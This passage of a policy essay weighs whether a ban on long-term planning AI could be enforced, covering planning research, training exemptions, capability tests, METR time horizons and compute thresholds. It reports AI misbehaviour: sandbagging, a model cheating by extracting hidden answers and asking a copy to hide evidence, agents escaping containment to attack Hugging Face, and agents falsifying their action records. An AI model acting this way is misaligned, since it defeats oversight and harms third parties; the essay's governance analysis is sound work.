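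Hanna and Ameisen turn this result into a definition with two tests. A model plans forward if an internal representation of a later word causes it to write that word. It also plans backward if the same representation shapes the words in between so that the later word fits. Suppose a model reads "The capital of Texas", already represents "Austin" internally, and later writes "Austin" because of that representation. It passes the first test but probably fails the second, because it would have written "is" next anyway.

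Hanna and Ameisen applied the tests to Qwen-3, a family of open models from Alibaba. One task was to continue "Someone who handles financial records is", where the right next word is "an" only because "accountant" comes after it. The smallest models always wrote "a". The model with 14 billion parameters wrote "an" in more than 80 per cent of the cases that called for it. When they switched off the features for the planned word, performance on those cases fell. When they amplified the features in models that had failed, including those with 4 and 8 billion parameters, performance rose sharply.

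That is planning one word ahead, and the same models planned much less when writing rhyming couplets. When Hanna and Ameisen altered the features that represent the rhyme at the end of the first line, the larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, compared with a normal rhyming accuracy of about 60 per cent. The words before the rhyme also changed, but these changes did not help the models reach the new rhyme, which they produced just as often when given their original second line as a lead-in. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that planning several tokens ahead is rare even in the 14-billion-parameter model.

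*What's the plan?* (2026) draws a stronger conclusion from similar evidence. It reports implicit planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, because shifting their internal activity towards another rhyme changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. The disagreement is partly about the standard of proof. Hanna and Ameisen also saw the intermediate words change, but they asked in addition whether the new words made the new rhyme easier to reach.

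Ma and Rui show how an inspector who relied on classifiers could report plans that a model makes little or no use of. They trained simple classifiers to read a model's internal state at the line break and predict the coming rhyme, which worked well in the larger Qwen, Gemma and Llama models. To test whether the models used this information, they replaced that state with one from a poem with a different rhyme. Only Gemma-3-27B responded strongly, writing the substitute rhyme up to 63 per cent of the time. That estimate comes from five pairs of prompts and has an uncertainty range of 48 to 78 per cent. Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B hardly reacted, because they kept referring back to the rhyme word itself.

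All of these plans are a few words long, too short to worry anyone. Xu and colleagues measured how much further ahead a model can plan internally. In their puzzle, several paths of equal length lead out from a central point. The model receives a list of the links between points and the name of the point at the end of one path, and must name the first point on that path without writing anything else. The links near the centre don't show which path is the right one, so the model has to trace the path internally.

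A small network trained from scratch managed three steps of look-ahead. GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B could learn puzzles of up to five steps. GPT-5.4 managed seven when shown examples, and might do better with training, which OpenAI does not offer to the public. These figures are generous, since a model passed at a given depth if it did detectably better than chance. When Xu and colleagues instead trained models to write out the path backwards from its end, the models solved puzzles with twenty steps, the most anyone tried, after only 20 training updates.

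A language model's written reasoning doesn't seem to follow a long hidden plan. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) tested how well a model's internal state predicts the next eight tokens of its reasoning, and found limited foresight. Longer foresight appeared only in tasks with a regular structure, such as working out whether a count is odd or even. On less regular tasks, the state at the start didn't reliably predict even the length of the reasoning.

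These limits help the ban in one respect. If a model has to write out any long plan, an inspector can read it, which is far easier than interpreting internal activity. However, the plan then exists only when the system runs. Xu and colleagues switched off GPT-5.4's written reasoning with a single setting, so the same trained model can run with or without the written steps that deeper planning seems to need. A regulator who examined the design could not tell which setting a customer would choose.

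The limits may not last either, since they reflect what models learn when training rewards only the final answer. Xu and colleagues point to earlier work by Saparov and colleagues (2025), in which even small networks learned to look at least 15 steps ahead internally after training on a mix of easy and hard puzzles. Forethought's list of learned methods also includes looped networks, which can compute for longer without writing anything by passing their internal state through the same layers repeatedly. If a law penalised visible plans, developers would have a reason to prefer such networks.

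Adding "or trained" to "designed" in a statute would still leave out some of these cases. The wording would cover a system whose reward depended on outcomes, but not a model that learned to prepare for the word "accountant" by predicting text, since that model was neither designed nor trained to produce plans. Hanna and Ameisen suspect that ordinary text prediction gives models little reason to plan, because the training text supplies the correct next word even where the model would have gone wrong. In many forms of RL, the model has to continue from its own mistakes, which they suggest may increase the pressure to plan. If so, unintended planning should grow during RL, the stage of training that developers have been expanding.

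### Exempting imitators and forbidding optimisation

Cohen's best reply is to look at what training selected for. A law could exempt systems that purely imitate people and forbid developers to optimise for long-run outcomes. A regulator would then examine the training data and the reward, without having to decide what counts as a plan inside a network.

Cohen used scalable oversight, in which weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones in a chain, to show why the difference matters. He told the Center for AI Policy that if every system in the chain imitates a human, the chain amounts to an organisation of humans, which he would welcome. If the systems are RL agents, a sufficiently advanced one could seize control of the reward and set it to the maximum for itself and all its overseers. The overseers would have no reason to report this, because the agent could always offer them more reward than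 people could.

But almost no commercial chatbot is a pure imitator. By Cohen's account, any RL from human feedback makes a model a reinforcement learner, so a strict exemption for imitators would cover the raw text predictor in the first stage of the billing example but very little that companies sell. Legislators could relax the exemption by disregarding rewards that arrive within, say, a day. That would allow the chatbot and the mathematics solver but still ban a model rewarded for annual profit.

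Developers could also optimise through imitation. Suppose a model proposes plan A 90 per cent of the time and plan B 10 per cent of the time, and that A succeeds 10 per cent of the time and B 80 per cent. The developer runs the model many times, keeps only the successful attempts and trains the model to imitate them. Each plan's new share is proportional to its old share multiplied by its success rate. That product is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for A and 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 for B, so B's share rises from 10 per cent to about 47 per cent. A second round raises it to about 88 per cent, and a third to about 98 per cent. Each round only trains the model to imitate recorded behaviour, but if "success" means profit after a year, the developer has optimised for a long-run outcome.

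Murfet's proposal to train on sequences of actions, observations and rewards raises the same difficulty, since a user could ask such a model to continue a record that ends in a high reward. An exemption would therefore have to cover only records of human behaviour that nobody had selected for their long-term results. Even these records would not be entirely free of such selection, because people publish the games of chess masters and the memoirs of successful founders more often than those of weaker players and failed founders.

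Another difficulty, which Cohen grants, is that someone might retrain an imitator to use its hidden ability for a different objective. That ability could be considerable. In his interviewer's example, predicting the next word of a 1946 news article may require a great deal of knowledge about that year. Cohen thought the retraining could be easy, but he wasn't sure.

The puzzle experiments suggest that bringing out new abilities in a model can be very easy in a narrow case. When training rewarded only the answer, models failed to learn puzzles of more than five steps, but they learned twenty-step puzzles after 20 updates that taught them to write the steps down. Hanna and Ameisen improved models that usually failed to write "an" by amplifying features the models already had. Neither experiment came close to turning an imitative model into a long-term planner. But they suggest that a model's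 ordinary output is a poor guide to what a little further training would bring out, and such training can take far less computation than the original run. An exemption with no upper limit on ability, as Cohen suggests, is safe only if the law also controls what people do with exempt models.

A limit on rewards also does not determine what a model does beyond the range of its training. When Xu and colleagues trained models only on five-step puzzles, the models could solve puzzles of up to eight steps, though less often as the number of steps increased. Yet models trained directly on six, seven or eight steps never did better than guessing. A developer that kept every training task under a day to comply with the law might likewise end up with a model that could manage a month-long project.

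The comparison is limited because steps in a puzzle don't correspond to days, and these models learned from correct answers rather than from RL. More importantly, a model that can plan for a month doesn't necessarily have a goal that lasts a month. Cohen's argument is about incentives, and training in short episodes never rewards a model for anything that happens after the episode ends. On that view, the ability to plan for a month is harmless until someone gives the model a month-long goal.

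In the billing example, the firm gave its agent a long-term goal in a single sentence. The agent has never been rewarded for staying switched on, but its invoices are more likely to be wrong in December if someone shuts it down in June. Whether it would act on that fact depends on whether training has led it to pursue instructed goals at any cost or only to carry out instructions as a conscientious employee would. A statute that covered only training would miss this agent in either case. To cover it, legislators would also need to prohibit operating a sufficiently capable system towards a goal beyond the permitted horizon.

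### Designs that would make the line real

Some researchers have tried to build the distinction between long-term planners and other systems into the design, so that a regulator could approve a training method or a type of machine. Cohen's boxed myopic agent is the purest attempt. It works in a sealed room, and its episode ends before the door opens. Cohen says an intelligent agent in the box might fully understand how its actions affect the outside world but would have no reason to care. A visitor who has worked with it can still share what they learned after leaving.

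His reasoning holds for an agent that maximises exactly the reward of the current episode. A neural network trained in short episodes might learn a different goal that only coincides with this one during training. If it happened to learn a goal that extends beyond the episode, the sealed room would not fully contain it, because it could influence the world through the advice that the visitor carries out.

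Google DeepMind's MONA (2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", changes how an agent's steps earn credit in training rather than confining the agent to a box. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an early step earns credit when the final result is good, even if nobody understands why the step helped. Under MONA, an overseer judges how promising each step looks for the future, and training uses that judgment together with the immediate reward. Later results do not affect the credit for earlier steps. An agent therefore gains nothing from setting up a multi-step trick if the overseer can't see the point of the first step.

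This would be a practical way to train language models for longer tasks, but the ban's definition, read literally, could cover it. The overseer approves of steps that seem likely to pay off in the long run, so the agent learns to prefer plans that the overseer thinks serve a distant goal. To allow the method, legislators would have to write an exception for long-term preferences that come only from human approval, and decide whether another AI system may give that approval in a person's place.

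Bengio's "Scientist AI", which he described with Cohen and others in their 2025 paper on superintelligent agents, would have no goal. It would explain observations and estimate the probability that a statement is true, but would not choose actions to bring about an outcome. Bengio hopes such a system could speed up research and check the proposed actions of riskier agents before they carry them out.

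But a good enough predictor provides most of what a planner needs. A user could write a short program that lists possible actions, queries Scientist AI for the probability that each would raise profits over ten years, carries out the best one and repeats. The user would then have made an LTPA without training anything, even though the developer had not built one and Scientist AI had only answered questions honestly, pursuing no goals. A ban that allowed Scientist AI would therefore have to forbid that program, and a regulator would have to judge from the combined system's behaviour whether it had become capable enough to be a concern.

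## Whether a regulator could measure planning ability

A ban with a wide definition depends heavily on its capability threshold. Only the threshold would separate a grid optimiser from an agent that could escape, or an honest user of Scientist AI from one who had built a dangerous planner around it. If nobody can measure ability reliably, a regulator would have to forbid all of these or guess which are dangerous. Many of the people who make these measurements doubt them. They write about companies' safety policies and AI regulation in general, so their doubts apply to the 2024 proposal only indirectly.

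### What a system can do and what it would do

Capability tests are meant to find out what a system can do when it tries, while propensity tests are meant to find out what it would do given the choice, especially if it believed nobody was watching. The results can differ. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that a model can be dangerous without being misaligned, for example when it obediently helps a malicious user.

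Cohen's argument that a safety test is either dangerous or a sham applies to propensity tests but not to capability tests, which don't require deceiving the agent. To find out whether an agent can break into a bank's network, an examiner can build a copy of the network, tell the agent that it is a copy and ask it to break in. A regulator would need only capability tests to apply the threshold, because the ban would forbid sufficiently capable planners whatever they intended to do. Evaluators already concentrate on capability. METR (2026) did so when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, because it thinks that current models' limited capabilities do more than their alignment to reduce the risk of a catastrophic loss of control. It expects alignment to matter more as models improve.

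Critics can answer that a system able to hide its aims may also hide its ability by deliberately underperforming, which researchers call sandbagging. In the Center for AI Policy interview, Cohen expected an agent that recognised a test to behave well so that people would deploy it. Under a ban, the agent would also have to look weak enough to be deployed, and it could learn from a published limit how weak to look. If the proposal's supporters reject propensity tests because agents may deceive the examiner, they can't take every low capability score at face value either.

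However, ability is harder to hide than intention. An agent can hide its aims by behaving well throughout training, which loses it no reward, but to hide its skill at programming it has to get programming tasks wrong, which lowers its reward. Reinforcement learning therefore pushes it to show its skill. The developer can also compare the examiner's results with training scores and customers' results. If a model finishes week-long projects for paying customers but fails hour-long ones in the test, the examiner has good reason to suspect that it is hiding its ability. This comparison doesn't help with the abilities that matter most here, such as evading a shutdown, because nobody trains or pays for them.

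When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, it checked whether the model was sandbagging, or underperforming on purpose. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025*, an automated review of the model's written reasoning helped establish that it probably wasn't. OpenAI's answers to a checklist also made METR more confident that the results weren't misleading. METR expected that extending this approach to much more capable models would take considerable work. A regulator would also need readable reasoning and truthful answers from the developer, and would have to get them from a company that may lose its product if the result is unfavourable.

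That company has a motive to want a low score, whether or not the model has one. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of research on AI risk, invited proposals for better capability tests in 2025. Its list of unsolved problems included how easily someone could fine-tune a model to do worse on a dangerous-capability test without an examiner noticing, and whether the examiner could reliably undo sandbagging by fine-tuning the model. Until someone answers the second question, the objection succeeds against any regulator who treats a low score as proof of weakness. It doesn't apply to a high score, because a model can't get one by hiding its ability.

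### How METR obtains a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* introduced METR's time horizon, the best-known measure of ability on long tasks, in 2025. A model's time horizon is how long skilled humans take to do the tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures an agent's time horizon. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt tasks. For most tasks, it defines the task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times, and it uses expert estimates where it has no reliable times. It then gives an agent six attempts at each task and fits a logistic curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the task's length. The 50 per cent horizon is the task length at which the predicted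 chance of success is 50 per cent.

Let t be the time a task takes a human and H the 50 per cent horizon, the value of t at which the predicted chance of success is 1/2. The predicted chance of success is p = 1/(1 + (t/H)^b), where b determines how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. The forum post *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 per cent and 25 minutes at 80 per cent, which imply that b is about 0.8. On the same curve, GPT-5 would reach 99 per cent reliability only on tasks of about half a minute or less. METR does not publish 99 per cent horizons, because measuring them would require many more tasks, all very short.

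A legal limit of one hour would forbid GPT-5 if the law measured it at 50 per cent reliability and allow it at 80 per cent. A single percentage in a statute can't suit every case, because the reliability an agent needs to be dangerous depends on whether it can fail unnoticed. If it can, a low success rate is enough: at 10 per cent per attempt, it has an 88 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts. If the first failure would alert people and get the agent shut down, it needs to be much more reliable.

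The time horizon also doesn't measure planning directly. METR records whether the model completed the task, not whether it compared ways of doing it. A model that has learned a standard solution might write in one go what a programmer would spend a day working out. METR warns against reading the horizon as how long an agent can work alone, and notes that agents usually finish several times faster than people. A supply-chain optimiser that schedules deliveries ten years ahead would have no horizon on METR's scale, because it can't attempt software tasks.

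METR chooses tasks that are likely to require some planning. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because many people could divide them up. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complex system in which each repair reveals new faults. Even so, a model could have a time horizon of 40 hours and no goal that lasts beyond the end of the task.

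The figure also depends on the kind of work. METR (2026) reported in a January note on the measure's limitations that horizons for mathematics are similar to those for software, but horizons for using a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models' vision is poor. It put Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. A statute that set a limit in hours would also have to specify the tasks.

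### GPT-5.6 Sol under a 40-hour limit

If a law forbade any system with a 50 per cent time horizon of more than 40 hours, the legality of GPT-5.6 Sol would depend on how the examiner scored cheating. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had run with the same agent software. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

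METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives a horizon of 11.3 hours and makes the model lawful. The estimate rises to 71 hours if METR discards the attempts that involved cheating, and to more than 270 hours if it counts them as successes. Either would make the model unlawful. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the lowest estimate runs from 5 to 40 hours, so it reaches the legal limit, and the interval for the middle estimate runs from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement.

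A developer would argue for counting cheating as failure, because a programmer who steals the answer hasn't done the job. If the ban is meant to prevent escapes, there is a case for counting it as success, since getting around the examiner's restrictions is close to the ability that legislators fear. But that would credit the model with long projects it never carried out. Discarding the attempts left METR without data on several of the long tasks that reveal most about a strong model. METR also believes that instructions and prompts affect how often a model cheats, so even with a fixed scoring rule, the result would depend partly on how the test is worded.

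A limit of 40 hours would be difficult to apply even to a model that never cheated. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it used. That set, which METR (2026) described in January, contains 228 tasks, 31 of which take people at least eight hours. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, only five take at least 16. A flaw in one of those five could noticeably change the result for a strong model.

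A government could pay for longer tasks. Timing 50 tasks of 40 hours with three professionals each would take 6,000 hours, or about three years of one person's full-time work. That is cheap for a regulator, but the human times would still be uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. To allow for an error of that size, a regulator enforcing a 40-hour limit would have to refuse any system measured above about 17 hours. In its own check in March, METR (2026) estimated that correcting for noise in the task times might reduce the leading models' 50 per cent horizons by about 30 per cent, but that the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60 per cent.

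ErnestScribbler found the trend much more stable than the levels, with doubling times changing by less than 10 per cent in every variation. That stability helps forecasters more than it helps a law with a fixed limit. At a doubling time of four months, an error by a factor of 2.3 amounts to about five months of progress. This would matter a great deal to a developer whose product became illegal five months early, but it might not matter to a legislator who thinks the alternative is losing control of the world's infrastructure.

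The time-horizon scale is also uneven. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and found that tasks which take people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI systems. Increasing the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If a law required the regulator to act each time the horizon grew tenfold, the regulator would be acting after very different amounts of progress.

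In November 2026, METR published a larger update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Its full title adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". The new tasks include much longer and more open-ended ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). Models did worse on work that required judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a similar result from the research group Epoch AI, which gave six models tasks from its own work and found that none met the standard it expects of employees.

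Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that METR's trend badly misleads people about real work. He cites OpenAI's internal data, in which the length of tasks that agents completed with 80 per cent success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. If he is right, a limit set on tidy software tasks would forbid systems that can't yet manage a long, messy project. This would matter less if the feared project were also tidy. CSIS notes that breaking into computer systems happens entirely in software and that developers train models heavily on skills that are easy to check. But keeping control of what the agent had seized would probably take the kind of judgment that models still lack.

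### Why a failed test proves little

A model that completes a task without cheating can do that task, but a failure shows only that the model did not do it with the instructions, tools and number of attempts it was given. Examiners try to bring out the most a model can do, which is called elicitation, but they can rarely be sure they have tried hard enough.

Even a perfectly set-up test can miss an ability if it includes too few attempts. If a model fails a task six times out of six, its true success rate could be as high as 39 per cent, because a model with that rate would fail all six attempts about one time in twenty. A model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts would fail all six 94 per cent of the time. If someone then ran 500 copies of that model, there would be a more than 99 per cent chance of at least one success, assuming the attempts were independent.

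More attempts would not show what a model could do with better software or a little more training. In its preliminary evaluation of GPT-4o in 2024, METR reviewed about 150 of the agent's failures and judged that around half might be fixable by general improvements to its training or scaffold. It then chose ten failed attempts and corrected one common fault, a tendency to jump to conclusions that the evidence didn't support. Four of the ten succeeded. The sample is tiny and the model is old, but a regulator who had certified GPT-4o as unable to do those tasks would have been wrong about some of them once that one fault was corrected. Open Philanthropy's list of unsolved problems includes how much such improvements add and when they should prompt a new test of a model already in use.

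Tests can still clear systems that are far below a threshold. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) proposes defining each dangerous ability by a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that is practical to run. One such test would check whether a model can guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making a biological weapon. Examiners would rarely need to run it, because they could use simpler tests of the skills it requires. A model that can't answer basic questions about laboratory work would almost certainly fail the full test.

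The tests that are easy to run become less useful as models begin to pass them. Karnofsky accepts that a model might pass even a limit eval without being able to cause the corresponding harm in the real world. But by then nobody would have a practical way to check, so he argues that people should act as though the model probably could. He wrote this about commitments under which a developer adds safeguards when a model reaches a certain ability. Under a ban, the same presumption would make the model illegal, so a false alarm would have much more serious consequences.

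Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, makes low scores even less trustworthy. METR observed substantial situational awareness in GPT-5.6 Sol, which reasoned about its evaluation environment. OpenAI also told METR about incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that the misbehaviour was so open, because OpenAI had caught it and would probably also have caught something worse. It said it might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, since that model might have learned to evade detection.

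This comes close to conceding Cohen's point about propensity tests. If good behaviour can be a bad sign, no result of such a test would reassure anyone, and METR says that checking for learned evasion is impossible without deep access to a developer's internal systems. The evidence that models hide their abilities is weaker. METR thought GPT-5 was probably not sandbagging, and GPT-5.6 Sol broke rules to raise its score, as would be expected from training for high scores. A model would need a reason to prefer a low score, and a ban would give it one only if it cared what happened to it after the test.

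### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their isolated environment during internal cybersecurity evaluations and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models were running with reduced safeguards, and an internal research model of about the same scale as GPT-5.6 Sol was mainly responsible.

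OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had been given tasks that were impossible by mistake and were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked.

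The evaluation was a capability test. Cohen had warned about the danger of giving an agent a real opportunity in order to see what it would do, but OpenAI had not meant to give these agents any opportunity. The incident therefore supports the broader claim that measuring ability can be dangerous too. An examiner who wants to see the most that a model can do has a reason to remove its safeguards. A law requiring such tests for every system near the threshold would create more occasions for such accidents. CSIS concludes from the recent failures that tests should not perfectly reproduce sensitive real systems, but a regulator would also learn less from less realistic tests.

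The agents' behaviour fits Cohen's theory only in part. They tried to tamper with the process that would judge their success, much as he expects a capable agent to interfere with its reward. But some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, which an agent that cared only about its own score would have little reason to do. Understanding a scorer is also a far smaller aim than permanent control of human infrastructure. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances, or how their training had produced the behaviour.

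The incident also does not show that nobody can test such models safely. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June and that on-call staff decided not to stop the evaluation. A more cautious team might have prevented the attack. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* sets out a plan to improve containment, monitoring, alignment and incident response. Testing was not the only cause, because OpenAI has said that its agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May. Better test procedures would not remove behaviour that develops in training, which supports the case for controlling what developers build.

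The investigators also found that in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they examined, agents had falsified part of the record of their actions. All the cases they found were small, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the automated scorer, not people. But the investigators could not rule out that they had missed subtler cases. A regulator who relied on such records would need a copy that the agent couldn't alter.

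After the incident, METR proposed that independent researchers investigate the most serious cases of misbehaviour and try to establish the motives behind them. According to The Decoder, METR also wants companies to log such cases systematically. This would provide evidence of agents' propensity to misbehave without a staged test, because the agents would have had no reason to doubt that their work was real. It would help regulators understand agents that people can still stop. But if an agent were capable of taking over, it might be too late to investigate after the first serious incident.

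### Judging a system before anyone builds it

Cohen's alternative is a list of dangerous capabilities, with estimates of the resources and training that would produce them. The law would forbid training runs that matched the estimates. A developer could then tell from a project's plans whether it was legal, and no one would have to build and contain a forbidden system to test it.

Tests on weaker agents should reveal more about a stronger agent's abilities than about its intentions. Skills often improve by degrees, whereas good behaviour by weaker agents may reveal nothing about how an agent that can recognise a test would behave. If small training runs produce agents that can complete two of the ten steps in an escape, and larger runs produce agents that can complete five, a regulator has some basis for stopping before agents can complete all ten. The regulator would test only systems below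 the threshold, where sandbagging and accidents are less of a concern.

Somebody still has to write the list, and existing lists serve other purposes. Karnofsky's has six entries: helping a non-expert make chemical or biological weapons, helping a state make worse ones, making professional persuasion far cheaper, strengthening a state's cyber operations, speeding up the discovery of software vulnerabilities, and automating AI research. Long-term planning is not among them. Most of the entries concern what people might do with a model, and he chose them partly because each could lead to tens of billions of dollars or more in damage. Open Philanthropy's list is closer to what a ban would need. It includes the ability to adapt quickly to unfamiliar adversarial environments, which Open Philanthropy considers central to losing control of AI, and abilities that could undermine human oversight,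 such as scheming and situational awareness.

An entry on a list also has to be definite enough to apply, and the threshold for AI research shows how hard that is. In June, METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. METR's own measurement wasn't robust, so it relied on benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the general trend. The equivalent question about Anthropic became contentious in November, after METR spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR as saying that, on her reading of the report and of Anthropic's policy, Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's threshold of "dramatic acceleration". This was not a finding by Anthropic.

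If Cohen was right about the language models of 2024, a regulator could have left them alone. Two years later, an evaluator thinks one developer's models have crossed a threshold the company set for itself. That wouldn't automatically make them illegal under the ban. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers use the models mainly as assistants, with little fully autonomous work so far. An assistant that doubles the speed of research may still be unable to escape from anything. But if a company's own threshold allows this much disagreement, a statutory one would need much tighter wording.

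A regulator would also need better access than METR had. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the November report, and according to Infobae it removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. OpenAI's legal team had to approve METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. A law could fix this by giving inspectors the right to see the records and publish their conclusions.

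Estimating the resources is harder. Open Philanthropy notes that evaluators can measure what models do today but struggle to predict what later ones will do, and that the relationship between many capabilities and a model's size or training is not yet known. The estimates also go out of date. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. If developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same resources, a regulator could correctly judge a training run safe one year, and a run using the same resources could produce a forbidden agent the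 next.

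## Training compute as a stand-in for planning ability

The 2024 proposal would have regulators judge a system by the resources used to build it, chiefly training compute. Developers calculate this figure before a large training run because the run costs millions of dollars. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, add that a company renting out the chips can confirm the figure without seeing the model's design or data. They also think the measure is hard to cheat, because a developer can adjust a model to score lower on a particular test, but training with less compute and the same methods usually produces a weaker model. Compute also suits a ban on agents that might hide their abilities, because a model can't change how many operations went into training it.

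Osogami names the 2024 article in his objection to this measure. The other critics and defenders discuss compute thresholds in general, mostly those that trigger duties, so their arguments apply to a ban only by extension.

### Where to put the floor

Cohen put the exponent of his compute floor somewhere in the twenties or thirties, which leaves open who the law would cover. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that renting the chips for a training run of 10^26 operations would cost about $70 million. At that price, a run of 10^22 operations would cost about $7,000, so a floor there would bring university projects under the law. A run of 10^30 would cost about $700 billion, so a floor at that level would exempt every company in the world.

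The largest training runs so far are well below the upper end of Cohen's range. In *Keep the Future Human*, an essay calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, Aguirre (2025) proposed a cap of 10^27 operations and noted that no system had yet used that much. A floor of 10^30 would therefore have exempted every system that existed in March 2025, since each had used less than a thousandth of that compute. But Heim and Koessler report that training compute had been growing about fourfold a year, and at that rate a thousandfold gap would close in five years.

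Cohen told the Center for AI Policy that choosing the right floor requires confidence that nothing below it is a real risk to people. A regulator could base that confidence on experience. Osogami suggests, as an example, that existing language models trained with up to 10^24 operations have behaved well enough to count as very low risk. That would be a cautious starting point, but experience with those models may not apply to models built with newer methods.

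### The same ability for less compute

A common rule of thumb is that training a language model takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the network) for each token of data. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* describes one of the European Commission's reference models, which has 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. By this rule, training it took about 7.5 × 10^22 operations, the figure the Commission uses.

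A hypothetical model with 10^12 parameters, trained on 2 × 10^13 tokens, would take 6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train, so a law with a threshold of 10^26 operations would cover it. If better methods cut the compute needed for the same ability by two-thirds each year, a developer could match the model two years later with about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, well under the threshold. If they cut it to a sixth each year, the developer would need only about 3.3 × 10^24, which is also below the European Union's threshold of 10^25.

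Both rates are illustrations, and the true rate for planning is unknown. Aguirre cites a finding that the computation needed for a given level of image recognition performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year, which would put the invented model at 1.9 × 10^25 after two years. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) says the cost of training a model as good as GPT-4 had been falling about fourfold a year, but that figure includes cheaper chips as well as better methods. The developer would avoid a 10^26 threshold at any of these rates, but whether it would also avoid a 10^25 threshold within two years depends on which rate is right.

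A legislature could let the regulator lower the compute threshold as methods improve. The EU AI Act already allows the Commission to amend its threshold in response to algorithmic improvements or more efficient hardware. But if efficiency improved threefold a year, a threshold of 10^26 operations would have to fall to about 4 × 10^23 within five years. A training run of that size costs about $290,000 at Heim and Koessler's 2024 price. If machine-learning chips also kept doubling in performance per dollar every 2.1 years, the rate they report, the cost would be nearer $55,000. The ban would then have to restrict thousands of small companies, rather than the few giant ones it covered at first.

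The complaint in Europe is that the compute threshold catches too many models. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably cross it within months, and that the Commission had not committed to an update despite requests from experts and governments. Raising the threshold makes sense for a law that imposes paperwork, because a regulator learns little from another report on a model now considered ordinary. But a ban's threshold could rise only if someone showed that the systems below the new threshold were safe, not because many companies were crossing the old one.

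### Ability that comes from running the model

Osogami's objection would hold even if training methods stopped improving. An agent can use a language model to propose several next steps, score where each might lead, and explore the best ones further. Searching longer can improve its plans without adding to its training compute. A law that counts only training compute would treat the agent as equally capable whether it answers at once or searches for an hour.

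He thinks a compute threshold is much less reasonable once two agents with the same training can differ greatly in how they search. Regulators who have seen no trouble from models trained with up to 10^24 operations might allow models up to 10^25, assuming that somewhat more compute adds only a little risk, whatever else differs between the systems. He thinks this was reasonable while most language models shared one architecture and differed mainly in size and data.

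Ord estimates how large the gap could be. In the research he cites, using ten times more compute for inference (running the trained model) often improved performance as much as using 3 to 10 times more for pre-training, the initial training on large amounts of data. He takes a middle value of about 5. On that basis, a model trained with 10^24 operations and given 10,000 times the usual inference compute might perform like one trained with nearly 10^27. Using the low and high ends of the range instead would give about 10^26 and 10^28.

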